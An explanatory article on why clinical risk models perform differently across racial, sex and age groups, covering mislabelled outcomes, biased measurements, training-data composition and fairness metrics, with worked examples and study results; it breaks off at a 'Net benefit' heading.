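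The sensitivity figures are correct here only because the model finds diagnosed and undiagnosed cases equally well. Undiagnosed diabetes tends to be milder, so a real model would probably miss more of it. An audit would then overstate the model's sensitivity, and by more in the group with more undiagnosed cases.

Doctors may also miss heart failure more often in Black patients and women, as Kaur, Hughes and colleagues note in *Race, Sex and Age Disparities in the Performance of ECG Deep Learning* (2023). They trained a model to predict from electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity, whether patients would develop heart failure within five years, using diagnosis codes in Stanford's medical records as the label. By that label, 23.3% of Black patients and 18.3% of White patients developed heart failure, and the model underestimated risk for Black patients, especially women.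 If doctors did miss more cases in these groups, the true underestimate is larger than the one measured.

### Health costs as a label for health needs

A label can also be wrong because it records something other than illness. The best-known case is a commercial program that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined it in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. By industry estimates, tools of this type were applied to about 200 million Americans a year.

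The program used a patient's insurance claims from one year, including diagnoses, medicines and past costs, to predict total medical costs in the next. It did not use race. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified for the extra care automatically. For other patients above the 55th, the program prompted their doctor to consider it.

Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the 2013–2015 scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital and compared them with the patients' health in the year the program was predicting. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes, worse kidney function and more anaemia than White patients with the same score.

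The program nevertheless predicted costs about equally well for both races. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, average costs the next year were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. An auditor who checked the scores against actual costs would have found little bias.

The two results are compatible because Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They had less surgery and fewer visits to specialists, but more emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulty getting to a clinic or taking time off work, distrust of doctors, and discrimination by doctors. Lack of cover was not a reason, because all the patients had insurance.

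To test whether the label was the cause, they trained three new models on the same data, changing only the label. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
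| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from cost to illness almost doubled the share of Black patients among those selected for extra care. The new model was worse at finding expensive patients but better at finding ill ones, so the choice of label depends on whether the extra care is meant to save money or improve health.

The most often quoted figure from this work comes from a simulation, in which removing the bias raised the share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. Obermeyer and colleagues replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients from below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. They measured illness by the conditions patients turned out to have, which could not be known when a model made its prediction. The 26.7% is therefore a better guide to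 what a new label can achieve in practice.

Doctors corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who joined the extra-care programme, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health and cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758. Obermeyer discusses the industry's progress since then in KFF's podcast episode *Is AI (Still) Biased?* (2026).

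The better label counts a chronic condition only if a doctor has diagnosed it. If doctors miss more illness in Black patients, the true gap was wider than the recorded 4.8 against 3.8 conditions. Missed diagnoses are less of a problem for the blood tests and blood pressure readings, but these also cover only patients who were tested.

### Measurements that are less accurate in some groups

The predictors can also be wrong. A pulse oximeter shines red and infrared light through a finger to estimate how much of the blood's haemoglobin is carrying oxygen. Melanin, the pigment in skin, also absorbs light, and the devices tend to read too high on darker skin.

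Sjoding and colleagues (2020), in *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement*, compared oximeter readings with direct measurements of arterial blood. When the oximeter showed an apparently safe oxygen level of 92–96%, the true level was dangerously low (below 88%) in 11.7% of measurements from Black patients and 3.6% of those from White patients. In January 2025 the FDA proposed that manufacturers test oximeters on at least 150 people with a range of skin tones. Its earlier guidance had asked for ten people, at least two of them with dark skin.

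A model that used these readings to predict which patients will deteriorate would underestimate the risk for some Black patients. An audit could detect this if the label were accurate, but not if the label were faulty. If the label were death, for example, auditors would see more deaths among Black patients than the model had predicted.

Adding race to the model would correct the average error but not each person's, because the error depends on skin tone. Skin tone varies widely within racial groups, and medical records rarely include it. The quality of family history data can also differ by race, which is one argument for including race in a model.

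HbA1c, a blood test for diabetes, can be an input to a prediction model or part of the definition of the outcome it predicts. Researchers disagree about whether a given result means the same thing in every group. Red blood cells live for about three months and collect glucose throughout, so the test reflects average blood glucose over that time. Anything that shortens the cells' lives lowers the result. A gene variant carried by some Black Americans has this effect, so the test can miss diabetes in people who have the variant.

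Other evidence points in the opposite direction. Bergenstal and colleagues (2017), in *Racial Differences in the Relationship of Glucose Concentrations and Hemoglobin A1c Levels*, fitted glucose sensors to 104 Black and 104 White people with type 1 diabetes for 12 weeks. At the same average glucose, HbA1c was about 0.4 percentage points higher in the Black participants. If the same were true near the diagnostic threshold of 6.5%, a Black person could have a result of 6.6% and a White person with the same average glucose 6.2%, and only the Black person would be classed as having diabetes.

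Selvin and colleagues (2011), in *Racial Differences in Glycemic Markers*, found that Black adults also had higher results on blood tests that measure glucose attached to other proteins. Red blood cells do not affect those tests, so at least part of the racial difference in HbA1c probably reflects a real difference in glucose. This is compatible with Bergenstal and colleagues' result, because Black Americans may have higher glucose on average while HbA1c exaggerates the difference. Bergenstal and colleagues studied people with type 1 diabetes, and nobody has shown that their result applies equally to people close to the threshold for type 2.

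Because of this dispute, the CDC counts of undiagnosed diabetes and the label that Liu and colleagues used, which both rely partly on HbA1c, may include too many Black adults or too few. Obermeyer and colleagues found that HbA1c was 0.6 points higher in Black patients than in White patients with the same score. A 0.4-point difference caused by the test itself would explain most of that gap, but not the differences in blood pressure or kidney function, so their conclusion does not depend on HbA1c.

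### Ways to correct the records

The most direct remedy is to measure the outcome in everyone, as NHANES does, instead of relying on diagnoses. This works if the test is equally accurate in every group and if the people who take it resemble those who do not. Hu and colleagues had to exclude 31,382 adults who had no fasting glucose result. These adults had a lower rate of diabetes than the sample as a whole, and survey weights can only partly correct for this. Testing is also expensive, and a ten-year forecast would require repeated tests.

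A cheaper approach is to test a random sample of the people without a diagnosis, which statisticians call a validation subsample. Suppose a health system with the same rates of undiagnosed diabetes as in groups A and B tests 300 people without a diagnosis from each group. It would expect to find about 10 cases in group A and 20 in group B. The 95% confidence intervals would be about 2–6% and 4–10%, so even 600 blood tests might not show which group has more undiagnosed disease. The sample must be random, because results from only people who ask for a test, or whom a doctor already suspects of being ill, will not apply to everyone else.

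Researchers who know how often doctors miss the disease can correct the recorded rates by calculation:

true base rate = (recorded rate − f) / (s − f)

Here s is the share of ill people with a diagnosis, and f is the share of healthy people with a mistaken one. With no mistaken diagnoses, the formula gives 12% / 0.80 = 15% for group A and 9% / 0.60 = 15% for group B.

Correcting each person's risk score in this way requires the stronger assumption that doctors are equally likely to diagnose everyone in the group who is ill. Suppose two-thirds of the cases in group B are in insured people, and doctors diagnose 75% of those cases but only 30% of the cases in uninsured people, or 60% overall. If an insured and an uninsured person both have a true risk of 15%, a model trained on the records would give them risks of 11.3% and 4.5%. Dividing both by 0.60 gives 18.8% and 7.5%, so the correction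 is right on average across the group, but it overestimates the insured person's risk and leaves the uninsured person's at half its true value.

Researchers cannot work out s from the records alone. The recorded rate would be 9% if 15% of the group were ill and doctors had diagnosed 60% of them, but also if 9% were ill and doctors had diagnosed them all. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, make the general point that different causal explanations can fit the same data, so researchers need experiments or outside knowledge to choose between them. When something important is unmeasured, they recommend testing how much the results depend on it. For group B, if s could plausibly be between 50% and 70%, the true base rate would be between about 13% and 18%.

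## How a group's share of the training data affects its errors

Even when every group's labels are accurate, a model can make more errors in one group than in another. The usual explanation, that the training data include too few people from the group with more errors, is sometimes correct. But in several recent experiments, researchers changed a group's share of the training data and saw little or no change in its errors.

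### Why the largest group has the most influence

Training adjusts a model to make its average error over everyone in the training data as small as possible. If nine people in ten belong to group A and the rest to group B, lowering group A's error by one percentage point improves the average nine times as much as lowering group B's error by one point. When no single version of the model suits both groups, training therefore produces one close to the version that suits group A.

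A small share of the training data does a group no harm if the same facts about a person imply the same risk in that group as in the larger one. Suppose the training data include 1,000 people aged 50 with a BMI of 30, of whom 900 are in group A and 100 in group B, and that 10% of each group have diabetes. A model that uses only age and BMI will estimate a risk of about 10%, which is right for both groups. Group B benefits from the data on group A, because an estimate from its own 100 members would be much less precise.

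Now suppose that 10% of these people have diabetes in group A but 20% in group B. The model still has to give all of them the same risk, and the value that minimises the average squared error is

0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 20% = 11%

This is one point too high for group A and nine points too low for group B.

Developers can avoid this by adding group as a predictor, so that the model estimates a separate risk for group B. But that estimate depends on only 100 people, about 20 of them ill, so its 95% confidence interval is about 12% to 28%, compared with about 8% to 12% for group A. Group B's estimate is right on average, but it could be far from the true risk in any one version of the model.

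Having a small share of the training data increases a group's errors in two situations. In the first, the link between predictors and disease differs between groups and the model does not account for the difference. In the second, the model estimates that link separately for the group, but from few people.

### Noise, bias and variance

In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) split each group's error into three parts, each with its own remedy. One part is called "bias", a statistical term that does not mean prejudice here.

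| Part of the error | What it is | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | The error that would remain with the best possible prediction from the available predictors | Measuring more predictors |
| Bias | The error that arises because the model's typical prediction differs from the best possible one | A more flexible model, or one that allows for differences between groups |
| Variance | The error that arises because models trained on different samples of people give different predictions | Data on more people from the group |

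The difference in error between groups A and B is then

(noise A − noise B) + (bias A − bias B) + (variance A − variance B)

For squared error, the three parts add up to the total error. For yes-or-no predictions, Chen and colleagues give the parts weights that can be negative. For example, when a model's typical prediction is wrong, variance can reduce the error, because some training samples will happen to produce a model that gets the right answer.

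The example above shows how the parts trade off. An ill person counts as 1 and a healthy person as 0, and the error is the squared difference between this number and the estimated risk. For group B, the noise is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The table compares a shared estimate with a separate one when group B makes up 100 of the 1,000 people and when it makes up 10.

| Members of group B | Estimate | Noise | Bias | Variance | Total error |
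|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Shared | 0.1600 | 0.0081 | 0.0001 | 0.1682 |
| 100 | Separate | 0.1600 | 0 | 0.0016 | 0.1616 |
| 10 | Shared | 0.1600 | 0.0098 | 0.0001 | 0.1699 |
| 10 | Separate | 0.1600 | 0 | 0.0160 | 0.1760 |

Group B does better with its own estimate when it has 100 members, but with the shared estimate when it has 10, even though the shared estimate is almost ten points too low. Chen and colleagues also found that separate models did worse in practice. When they trained one for each group, error rates rose in every group because each model had less data.

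Noise is by far the largest part of the error in this example. In group A it is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Even a perfect model would have a squared error 0.07 higher in group B, only because group B's risk is closer to 50%, where outcomes are hardest to predict. Chen and colleagues prove that when noise differs between groups, developers can equalise the errors only by measuring something new about people or by making the predictions for at least one group worse than they need to be.

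Researchers estimate variance by retraining a model on many random samples and measuring how much its predictions change. Noise and bias are harder to tell apart, because with many predictors nobody knows what the best possible prediction is. But noise is the same for any two models that use the same predictors, so it cancels out when researchers compare the models' errors.

Chen and colleagues used the notes of 25,879 intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital to predict who would die there. Hispanic patients had the lowest error, although they were only 3.4% of the total and White patients were 70.8%. Patients recorded as "other" had the highest error. Hispanic and Black patients had very different error rates, although almost the same share of each group died (10.3% and 10.9%). Among cancer patients, error rates ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups. Chen and colleagues suggest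 collecting more predictors or more patients where gaps are this wide.

They also predicted people's incomes from census data. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people cut the gap between men's and women's false negative rates by 40%, but they estimated that a gap of about four percentage points would remain even with unlimited data.

### How error falls as a group's data grow

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, proposed a formula, known as a scaling law, for the error in a group g:

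error ≈ σ² × n_g^(−p) + τ² × n^(−q) + δ

- n_g is the number of people from the group in the training data, and n is the total number of people.
- σ² sets the size of the part of the error that only the group's own data can reduce.
- τ² sets the size of the part that data from any group can reduce.
- p and q set how quickly these two parts shrink as the data grow.
- δ is the error that remains however much data the developers collect. It includes the noise and any bias that more data cannot remove.

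The values of σ², τ² and δ can differ between groups. If developers train a separate model for each group, other groups' data have no effect and τ² is zero. If group membership makes no difference to the prediction, σ² is zero and only the total number of people matters. Many models fall between these two cases. For example, a model might assume that age and weight have the same effect on everyone but that each group has its own baseline risk. Everyone's data help estimate the effects of age and weight, but only data from a group's members help estimate its baseline risk.

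Suppose τ² = 0, σ² = 1, p = 0.5 and δ = 0.10. With 10,000 people from a group, the error is 1/√10,000 + 0.10 = 0.11, or 11%. With 400 people, it is 15%. The second row below shows the errors if δ is 0.14 instead, perhaps because the available predictors are less informative in that group.

| People from the group | 400 | 1,600 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error if δ = 0.10 | 15% | 12.5% | 11% | 10.1% |
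| Error if δ = 0.14 | 19% | 16.5% | 15% | 14.1% |

If the larger group has 10,000 people, the smaller one has 400, and both have a δ of 0.10, the gap in their error rates is four percentage points. Recruiting another 1,200 people from the smaller group cuts the gap to 1.5 points, and making the groups equal in size removes it. If the smaller group's δ is 0.14 instead, the gap starts at eight points and is still four when the groups are equal in size, however large they are.

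The formula also shows why a sample that mirrors the population may not give the lowest average error. Suppose one group is 10% of the population, both groups have the values in the first row of the table, and developers can collect data on 10,000 people. A proportional sample would include 1,000 people from the smaller group, but the average error over the whole population is lowest with about 1,900. The smaller group's error then falls from 13.2% to 12.3%, while the larger group's rises by less than 0.1 percentage points. Each extra person reduces error more in the smaller group because that group has fewer people in the sample.

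In real data, p is often lower than 0.5, so extra people help less. Rolf and colleagues fitted the formula to photographs of skin lesions and estimated p at 0.20 for patients aged 55 and over and 0.13 for younger patients. At those values, halving the part of a group's error that depends on its own data would take about 32 times as many patients for the older group and about 200 times as many for the younger group. Photographs of older patients seemed to improve predictions for younger ones, but not the reverse.

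These estimates are unstable, and Rolf and colleagues warn against taking them literally. In one test they drew ten pilot samples of 5,000 book reviews, then used the formula to choose the best mix of two genres for a new training set of 40,000. The recommended share for one genre ranged from almost zero to 82%. The formula helps explain why a gap might persist, but a developer cannot use a small pilot study to work out how many people to recruit.

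### Diabetes models from mostly White cohorts

*Assessing racial bias in type 2 diabetes risk prediction algorithms* (Cronjé, Katsiferis and colleagues, 2023) tested three American models on 9,987 NHANES participants from 1999–2010 without diagnosed diabetes, 8,674 of them White and 1,313 Black. One model was built on data from the children of the original Framingham participants, a cohort that was 99% White. Another was built on data from the Atherosclerosis Risk in Communities (ARIC) study, whose participants were 85% White and 15% Black. The third was the prediabetes questionnaire that CDC publishes.

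NHANES does not follow its participants over time, so Cronjé and colleagues compared each group's average predicted risk with national statistics on new cases. For the 1999–2000 participants, the Framingham model predicted that 7% of White adults and 6% of Black adults would develop diabetes within eight years. The national figures were 5% and 8%. The model therefore overestimated risk in White adults, underestimated it in Black adults, and wrongly predicted that White adults had the higher risk.

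The ARIC model, from the more diverse cohort, was also miscalibrated. On average it predicted 1.22 times the observed number of cases in Black adults and 2.31 times in White adults. White adults made up 85% of its cohort, so if a group's share were the main influence on its errors, we would expect the model to be more accurate for them. The questionnaire flagged about half of all participants and also overestimated risk more in White adults, although some overestimation is expected in a test that also screens for prediabetes.

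This comparison cannot isolate the effect of each cohort's make-up, because the models also use different predictors. The ARIC formula includes age and race, but the Framingham formula includes neither. Cronjé and colleagues suspect that all three models omit social factors, such as education and access to health care, that raise the risk for Black Americans. If so, the models need more predictors, and recruiting more Black participants would not be enough.

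Age may also explain part of the result. The national rates are age-adjusted, which means they are calculated as if every group had the same mix of ages, but the Black participants in NHANES were about five years younger than the White participants. A correct model would therefore predict a lower risk for them than the national figure for Black adults.

### Experiments that change the mix of images

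To find out whether a group's share causes its errors, researchers need to change the share and keep everything else the same. *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment that did this with chest X-rays. The researchers trained neural networks to recognise 14 conditions, such as pneumonia and a collapsed lung, using sets of 48,568 images in which women's share was 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. The number of images showing each condition was the same for both sexes. They repeated the experiment with 20 random splits of the data and tested every model on men and women separately.

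Models trained only on images of one sex did worse on the other. Even when a sex made up 25% of the images, the average result for that sex was significantly worse than with a balanced set. But a balanced set worked about as well for each sex as a set of the same size containing only that sex. The pattern also appeared in a second collection of X-rays and with two other types of network.

For several years this was among the clearest evidence that a group's share matters, but later results are more mixed. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) cites two studies of medical images in which accuracy for women stayed the same, or sometimes fell, as women's share of the training data rose.

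Alloula and colleagues ran experiments on chest X-rays, photographs of skin lesions, online comments and coloured digits. For each characteristic, such as sex, age or the source of an image, they made training sets of equal size in which one group's share rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. Changing a group's share changed accuracy by between zero and about 14 percentage points. A model for chest X-rays was equally accurate for older patients whether or not its final round of training included any. A model for skin lesions was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when its final round of training included none from that source.

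The usual explanations did not predict which groups would benefit from a larger share of the training data. Some groups that had been scarce in the earlier data gained nothing, as did some for which the model's initial accuracy had been among the lowest.

Alloula and colleagues propose a different explanation. A neural network converts each image into a long list of numbers before making its prediction. If the lists for two groups are similar, examples from one group also improve predictions for the other, so each group's share of the training data matters little. If the lists are far apart, predictions for each group depend on that group's own examples. In the experiments, a group's share did matter more when the lists were further apart. Alloula and colleagues also prove a limited version of the idea: if two groups' lists are almost the same among ill people and among healthy people, retraining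 the last step of the network on a different mix of the groups can barely change the accuracy of predictions for either group.

A difference in the models' earlier training may help explain the two sets of results. Alloula and colleagues began with models already trained on a random sample containing both groups, and changed the mix only in a second round of training. Larrazabal and colleagues began with a network trained on everyday photographs, so all the X-rays it learned from came from the mix under test.

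Two recent studies of scans also found differences in accuracy when the training data were extremely imbalanced. *An investigation of race bias in deep learning-based segmentation* (2025) describes a program that outlines the prostate on MRI scans. The program was significantly less accurate for Black patients than for White patients only when its training set contained no Black patients, but the researchers could easily have missed a smaller gap with 32 matched pairs of test patients. In *The influence of sample size and covariate distributions on neuroanatomical normative modeling* (2026), models of brain measurements had slightly larger errors when the training data contained ten men for every woman, or the reverse, and errors tended to be lower for the over-represented sex.

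### Experiments with glucose readings and medical records

Disease-risk models mostly use numbers and categories, such as age and blood pressure, so results from image-based models may not apply to them. Thomsen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Racial disparities in continuous glucose monitoring-based 60-min glucose predictions*, used glucose-sensor data that Bergenstal and colleagues had collected from Black and White people with type 1 diabetes. Their models used four readings from the past hour to forecast a person's glucose one hour ahead. For each of 205 participants, they trained models on 11 sets of 100 other people, with the White share rising from 0% to 100%. They then made a personalised version of each model by training it further on the participant's own earlier readings.

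The table gives the typical error in mmol/L for the two extreme mixes.

| Tested on | General model, trained on Black participants | General model, trained on White participants | Personalised, first trained on Black participants | Personalised, first trained on White participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White participants | 2.04 | 2.01 | 2.02 | 2.01 |
| Black participants | 2.05 | 2.06 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

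Replacing every Black person in the training data with a White person increased the error for Black participants by 0.04 mmol/L relative to White participants. This was statistically significant but only about 2% of the typical error. After personalisation, the difference was 0.02 mmol/L and no longer significant. The gap between age groups was much larger, with children's errors 0.48 mmol/L higher than adults' under the general models. The racial mix may have mattered so little because a person's own recent readings are informative whatever their race. A model that estimates risk from age, weight and family history uses less informative data, so it could be more sensitive to the mix.

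*Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (Tan, Shen and Chen, 2026) studied intensive-care records from 12 American hospitals, where the share of Black patients ranged from about 1% to 53%. The researchers trained a model on 1,000 patients from one hospital, added as many as 1,000 from another, and measured how accuracy changed for each racial group at the first hospital.

Raising a group's share of the training data did not reliably improve accuracy for that group, and neither did adding more of its members. The choice of which hospital's data to add made a large difference. For Black patients, adding data from the best hospital raised accuracy by 4.2 percentage points on average, and adding data from the worst lowered it by 4.1 points. At one hospital, adding data from any of the others improved accuracy for White and Black patients but reduced it for patients recorded as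 "other". Choosing hospitals where the group's patients had similar records did not reliably help.

Tan and colleagues also calculated each group's mean discrepancy, the difference between the share of the group for whom the model predicts the outcome and the share who have it. Groups with a larger difference tended to have lower accuracy. They interpret this as a sign that differences in base rate matter more than a group's share of the data. But part of the relationship is arithmetic. If 10% of a group die and the model predicts death for 16%, at least 6% of its predictions for that group must be wrong.

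The evidence here that a group's share matters little is weaker than it first appears. Adding a hospital changes treatments, record-keeping and death rates as well as the racial mix, and any of those other changes could hide an effect of the mix. Tan and colleagues also tested each model on only 400 patients, which would include about seven Black patients at a hospital where 1.7% of patients are Black. In a second dataset, from Boston, adding emergency admissions to the training data for urgent admissions lowered accuracy for Black patients by 4.2 points, but the dataset had only 17 Black patients with urgent admissions.

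*Building a Machine Learning Model to Predict Postpartum Depression* (2025) tests the effect of a group's share more directly by removing White patients from the training data. The original model had an AUC of 0.713 for Hispanic patients and slightly over 0.72 for Black and White patients. Removing White patients did not fully close this gap. The original gap in this cohort could have been due to chance, although a similar gap in a second dataset was statistically significant.

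### Gaps that a group's share does not explain

Researchers often attribute less accurate predictions for a group to its small share of the training data without testing that explanation. Zheng, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Pancreatic cancer risk prediction using deep sequential modeling*, trained a model on the diagnoses and prescriptions of 210,848 US veterans, including 18,126 with pancreatic cancer. For cancer within 12 months, the model's AUC was 0.901 in White patients and 0.870 in Black patients. The researchers attribute this difference to the larger number of White patients in the data, but they did not train models on data with a different racial mix.

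Their results for women do not fit that explanation. Women made up only 13% of the training data, a smaller share than Black patients (17% of those whose race was known), and had only 505 of the cancer cases, compared with 3,038 for Black patients. Yet the AUC was slightly higher for women (0.900) than for men (0.892). The evidence on women is thin, since the test data included only 45 women with the cancer. The result also depends on the measure. Among the 1,000 patients with the highest risk scores, the model improved on a forecast from age and sex alone by more for men than for women, and by more for White patients than for Black patients.

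The clearest evidence that diabetes and heart disease models can perform differently on groups of equal size comes from comparisons by age. In *Disparate Model Performance and Stability in Machine Learning Clinical Support*, Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2024) analysed seven public datasets, splitting two of them into two samples each. They compared two equally sized groups in each dataset, the youngest 40% of people and the oldest 40%. They also trained models on increasing amounts of data and extrapolated the trend to estimate how much more data the group with the lower AUC would need to match the other.

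| Dataset | People | AUC, older | AUC, younger | Extra data needed to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes 1 | 768 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 192%, older |
| Diabetes 2, first sample | 4,400 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 112%, older |
| Diabetes 2, second sample | 4,400 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 129%, older |
| Heart disease 1 | 920 | 0.63 | 0.73 | No amount would be enough, older |
| Heart disease 2 | 452 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 2%, younger |
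| Heart disease 3 | 4,240 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 46%, younger |
| Heart disease 4 | 10,000 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 8%, older |
| Heart disease 5, first sample | 1,300 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 5%, older |
| Heart disease 5, second sample | 1,300 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 33%, older |

The models were better at ranking younger people than older people in seven of the nine samples. The estimates of extra data are very rough. The two samples from the fifth heart disease dataset give 5% and 33%, and the sample with the wider gap gives the smaller figure. Several models also performed poorly for everyone, with AUCs not far above 0.5.

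Women's share of the samples ranged from about 22% to 66%, although Bilionis and colleagues also describe men and women as equally represented. Of the eight samples that recorded sex, men had the higher AUC in three, women had the higher AUC in three, and two showed no significant difference.

Variance may explain part of the age gap. When Bilionis and colleagues retrained their models on different samples of the same data, predictions switched between ill and healthy more often for older people than for younger people in four of the nine samples. They found no such difference between men and women.

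The groups' different age ranges may be another cause. In the second diabetes dataset, the younger group covered ages 5 to 65 and the older group 75 to 95. If risk varies more across 60 years of age than across 20, people in the younger group are easier to rank by risk, even if the model estimates every individual's risk equally well.

The same effect can raise a model's measured performance for a small minority. Ladhania, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Paradoxical inflation of prediction model performance measures in minority patient subgroups*, examined a model that predicts which surgical patients will still be using opioids long after their operation. Black patients made up less than 5% of the 24,040 patients, but the model's AUC was 0.93 for them and 0.86 for White patients.

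The Black patients varied more in pain, other illnesses and neighbourhood deprivation, so high-risk and low-risk patients were easier to tell apart among them. To test this explanation, Ladhania and colleagues matched each Black patient in the test data with one or two White patients who had similar characteristics. The AUC for White patients rose to 0.88 with one match and 0.89 with two, and the racial gap was no longer statistically significant. But matching closed only about a third of the gap, and the gap lost significance partly because the comparison included fewer White patients.

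## Measuring differences between groups

The studies above mostly compared groups by AUC or accuracy, but a model that ranks patients equally well in two groups can still miss more ill people in one. Researchers have defined several other fairness measures, each comparing one aspect of a model's performance between groups. Which group the model appears to serve worse often depends on the measure used.

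### One model and two groups

The table below adds a group B, in which the disease is twice as common, to the earlier example of group A.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Ill and flagged | 80 | 180 |
| Ill and not flagged | 20 | 20 |
| Healthy and flagged | 180 | 240 |
| Healthy and not flagged | 720 | 560 |

From these counts we can calculate most of the common measures.

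| Measure | Group A | Group B | Group that looks worse off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 26% | 42% | A if a flag helps people, B if it harms them |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 90% | A |
| False positive rate | 20% | 30% | B |
| Positive predictive value | 31% | 43% | A |
| Missed cases per 1,000 people | 20 | 20 | Neither |
| AUC, using only the flags | 0.80 | 0.80 | Neither |
| Net benefit per 1,000 people, at a 10% threshold | 60 | 153 | A |
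| Net benefit added by the model, compared with the best policy without one | 60 | 42 | B |

Which group has the higher rate of false alarms depends on how the rate is measured. Healthy people are more likely to be flagged in group B (30%, against 20% in group A), but flagged people are more likely to be healthy in group A (69%, against 57% in group B).

### Shares flagged

Demographic parity requires the model to flag the same share of each group. In the formulas below, P(flagged | A) means the probability that the model flags a member of group A.

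P(flagged | A) = P(flagged | B)

The disparate impact ratio divides one share by the other, which here gives 26% / 42% = 0.62. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (2014) proposed treating a ratio of 0.8 or less as a sign of disparate impact. The cut-off comes from the "four-fifths rule" in US hiring guidelines, which compares each group's hiring rate with the highest group's rate.

The 0.8 cut-off has little legal authority, even in employment. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, explain that courts give more weight to tests of statistical significance, and that an employer can defend a gap by showing a business need. The US Office of Personnel Management has removed references to the guidelines from its hiring regulations, after the Justice Department called the guidelines unlawful in an opinion dated June 9, 2026.

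The ratio also changes if we compare the people the model does not flag. If a model flags 2% of one group and 4% of another, the ratio is 0.5, far below the cut-off. The same model leaves 98% and 96% unflagged, a ratio of 0.98.

Demographic parity measures whether the same proportion of each group gets a test or treatment, regardless of who is ill. If 10% of group A and 20% of group B are ill, a perfect test would flag those proportions and so fail to meet demographic parity. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, make this objection and add that a model could pass by choosing the right people in one group and the wrong people in the other. The measure has one advantage in medicine because it doesn't use diagnosis labels, so missed diagnoses cannot distort it.

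### Error rates

Hardt and colleagues proposed two alternatives that take the outcome into account. Equal opportunity requires equal sensitivity:

P(flagged | ill, A) = P(flagged | ill, B)

Equal opportunity requires a model to be equally likely to find the disease in ill people from each group. The model in the example does not meet this standard, because it misses 20% of ill people in group A and 10% in group B. Equal opportunity does not limit false alarms, so a model that flagged everybody would meet it.

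Equalised odds adds a second condition, that the false positive rates are also equal:

P(flagged | healthy, A) = P(flagged | healthy, B)

The equalised odds difference summarises both comparisons in one number. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, a proposed procedure for auditing clinical models, define it as the larger of the two gaps:

max(|80% − 90%|, |20% − 30%|) = 10 percentage points

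This figure does not show that the model is more likely to miss an ill person in group A but more likely to flag a healthy person in group B. It also weights missed cases and false alarms equally, although one may be far more harmful than the other.

### The meaning of a positive result

Predictive parity requires equal positive predictive values:

P(ill | flagged, A) = P(ill | flagged, B)

Predictive parity means that the same share of flagged patients are ill in each group. It matters to doctors deciding what to do about a positive result. If about 43% of flagged patients are ill in group B but 31% are in group A, a doctor who applies group B's figure to group A will overestimate the risk. Predictive parity covers only flagged patients, so a model could meet it while finding nine in ten cases in one group and one in ten in the other.

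### Risk scores

Calibration within groups requires each risk score to mean what it says in every group. For every score s:

P(ill | score s, A) = P(ill | score s, B) = s

To check whether a risk score is accurate for each group, researchers need to know how many people are ill as well as how many were flagged. Suppose that 200 people in each of two groups have a predicted risk of 30%, and that 60 are ill in group A and 80 in group B. The score is right for group A but too low for group B, whose true risk is 40%.

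To summarise such errors, auditors sort a group's members into bands of similar scores, find the difference between predicted and observed risk in each band, and average the differences, weighted by band size. This average can hide a large error in a small band. If predictions are right for 900 people, but 40% of the other 100 are ill when the model predicted 20%, the average error is only two percentage points. Roy and colleagues therefore also report the error in the worst band, which is 20 points in this example.

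*Designing equitable algorithms* treats calibration as a fairness principle in its own right, because a clinic that applies one threshold to calibrated scores makes the same decision about people with the same estimated risk. But calibrated scores can still be too crude to be useful. If the average risk were 10% in group A and 20% in group B, a model that gave everyone their group's average would be perfectly calibrated within each group. At a threshold of 15%, it would flag everyone in group B and nobody in group A.

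The AUC gap is the difference between the two groups' AUCs:

|AUC in A − AUC in B|

Each group's AUC measures how well the model separates ill people from healthy people within that group, and the gap is the difference between the two AUCs. When the model gives only two results, flagged or not flagged, the AUC equals (1 + sensitivity − false positive rate) / 2. This is 0.80 in both groups, so the gap is zero even though the groups have different rates of missed cases and false alarms.

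The AUC gap also misses errors in how the model ranks members of one group against members of the other. If a model halved every score in group A, the order within that group would stay the same. But an ill member of group A with a true risk of 30% would get a score of 15%, below a healthy member of group B with a score of 20%. *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction* (2020) therefore measures ranking across groups as well as within them.

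### Net benefit

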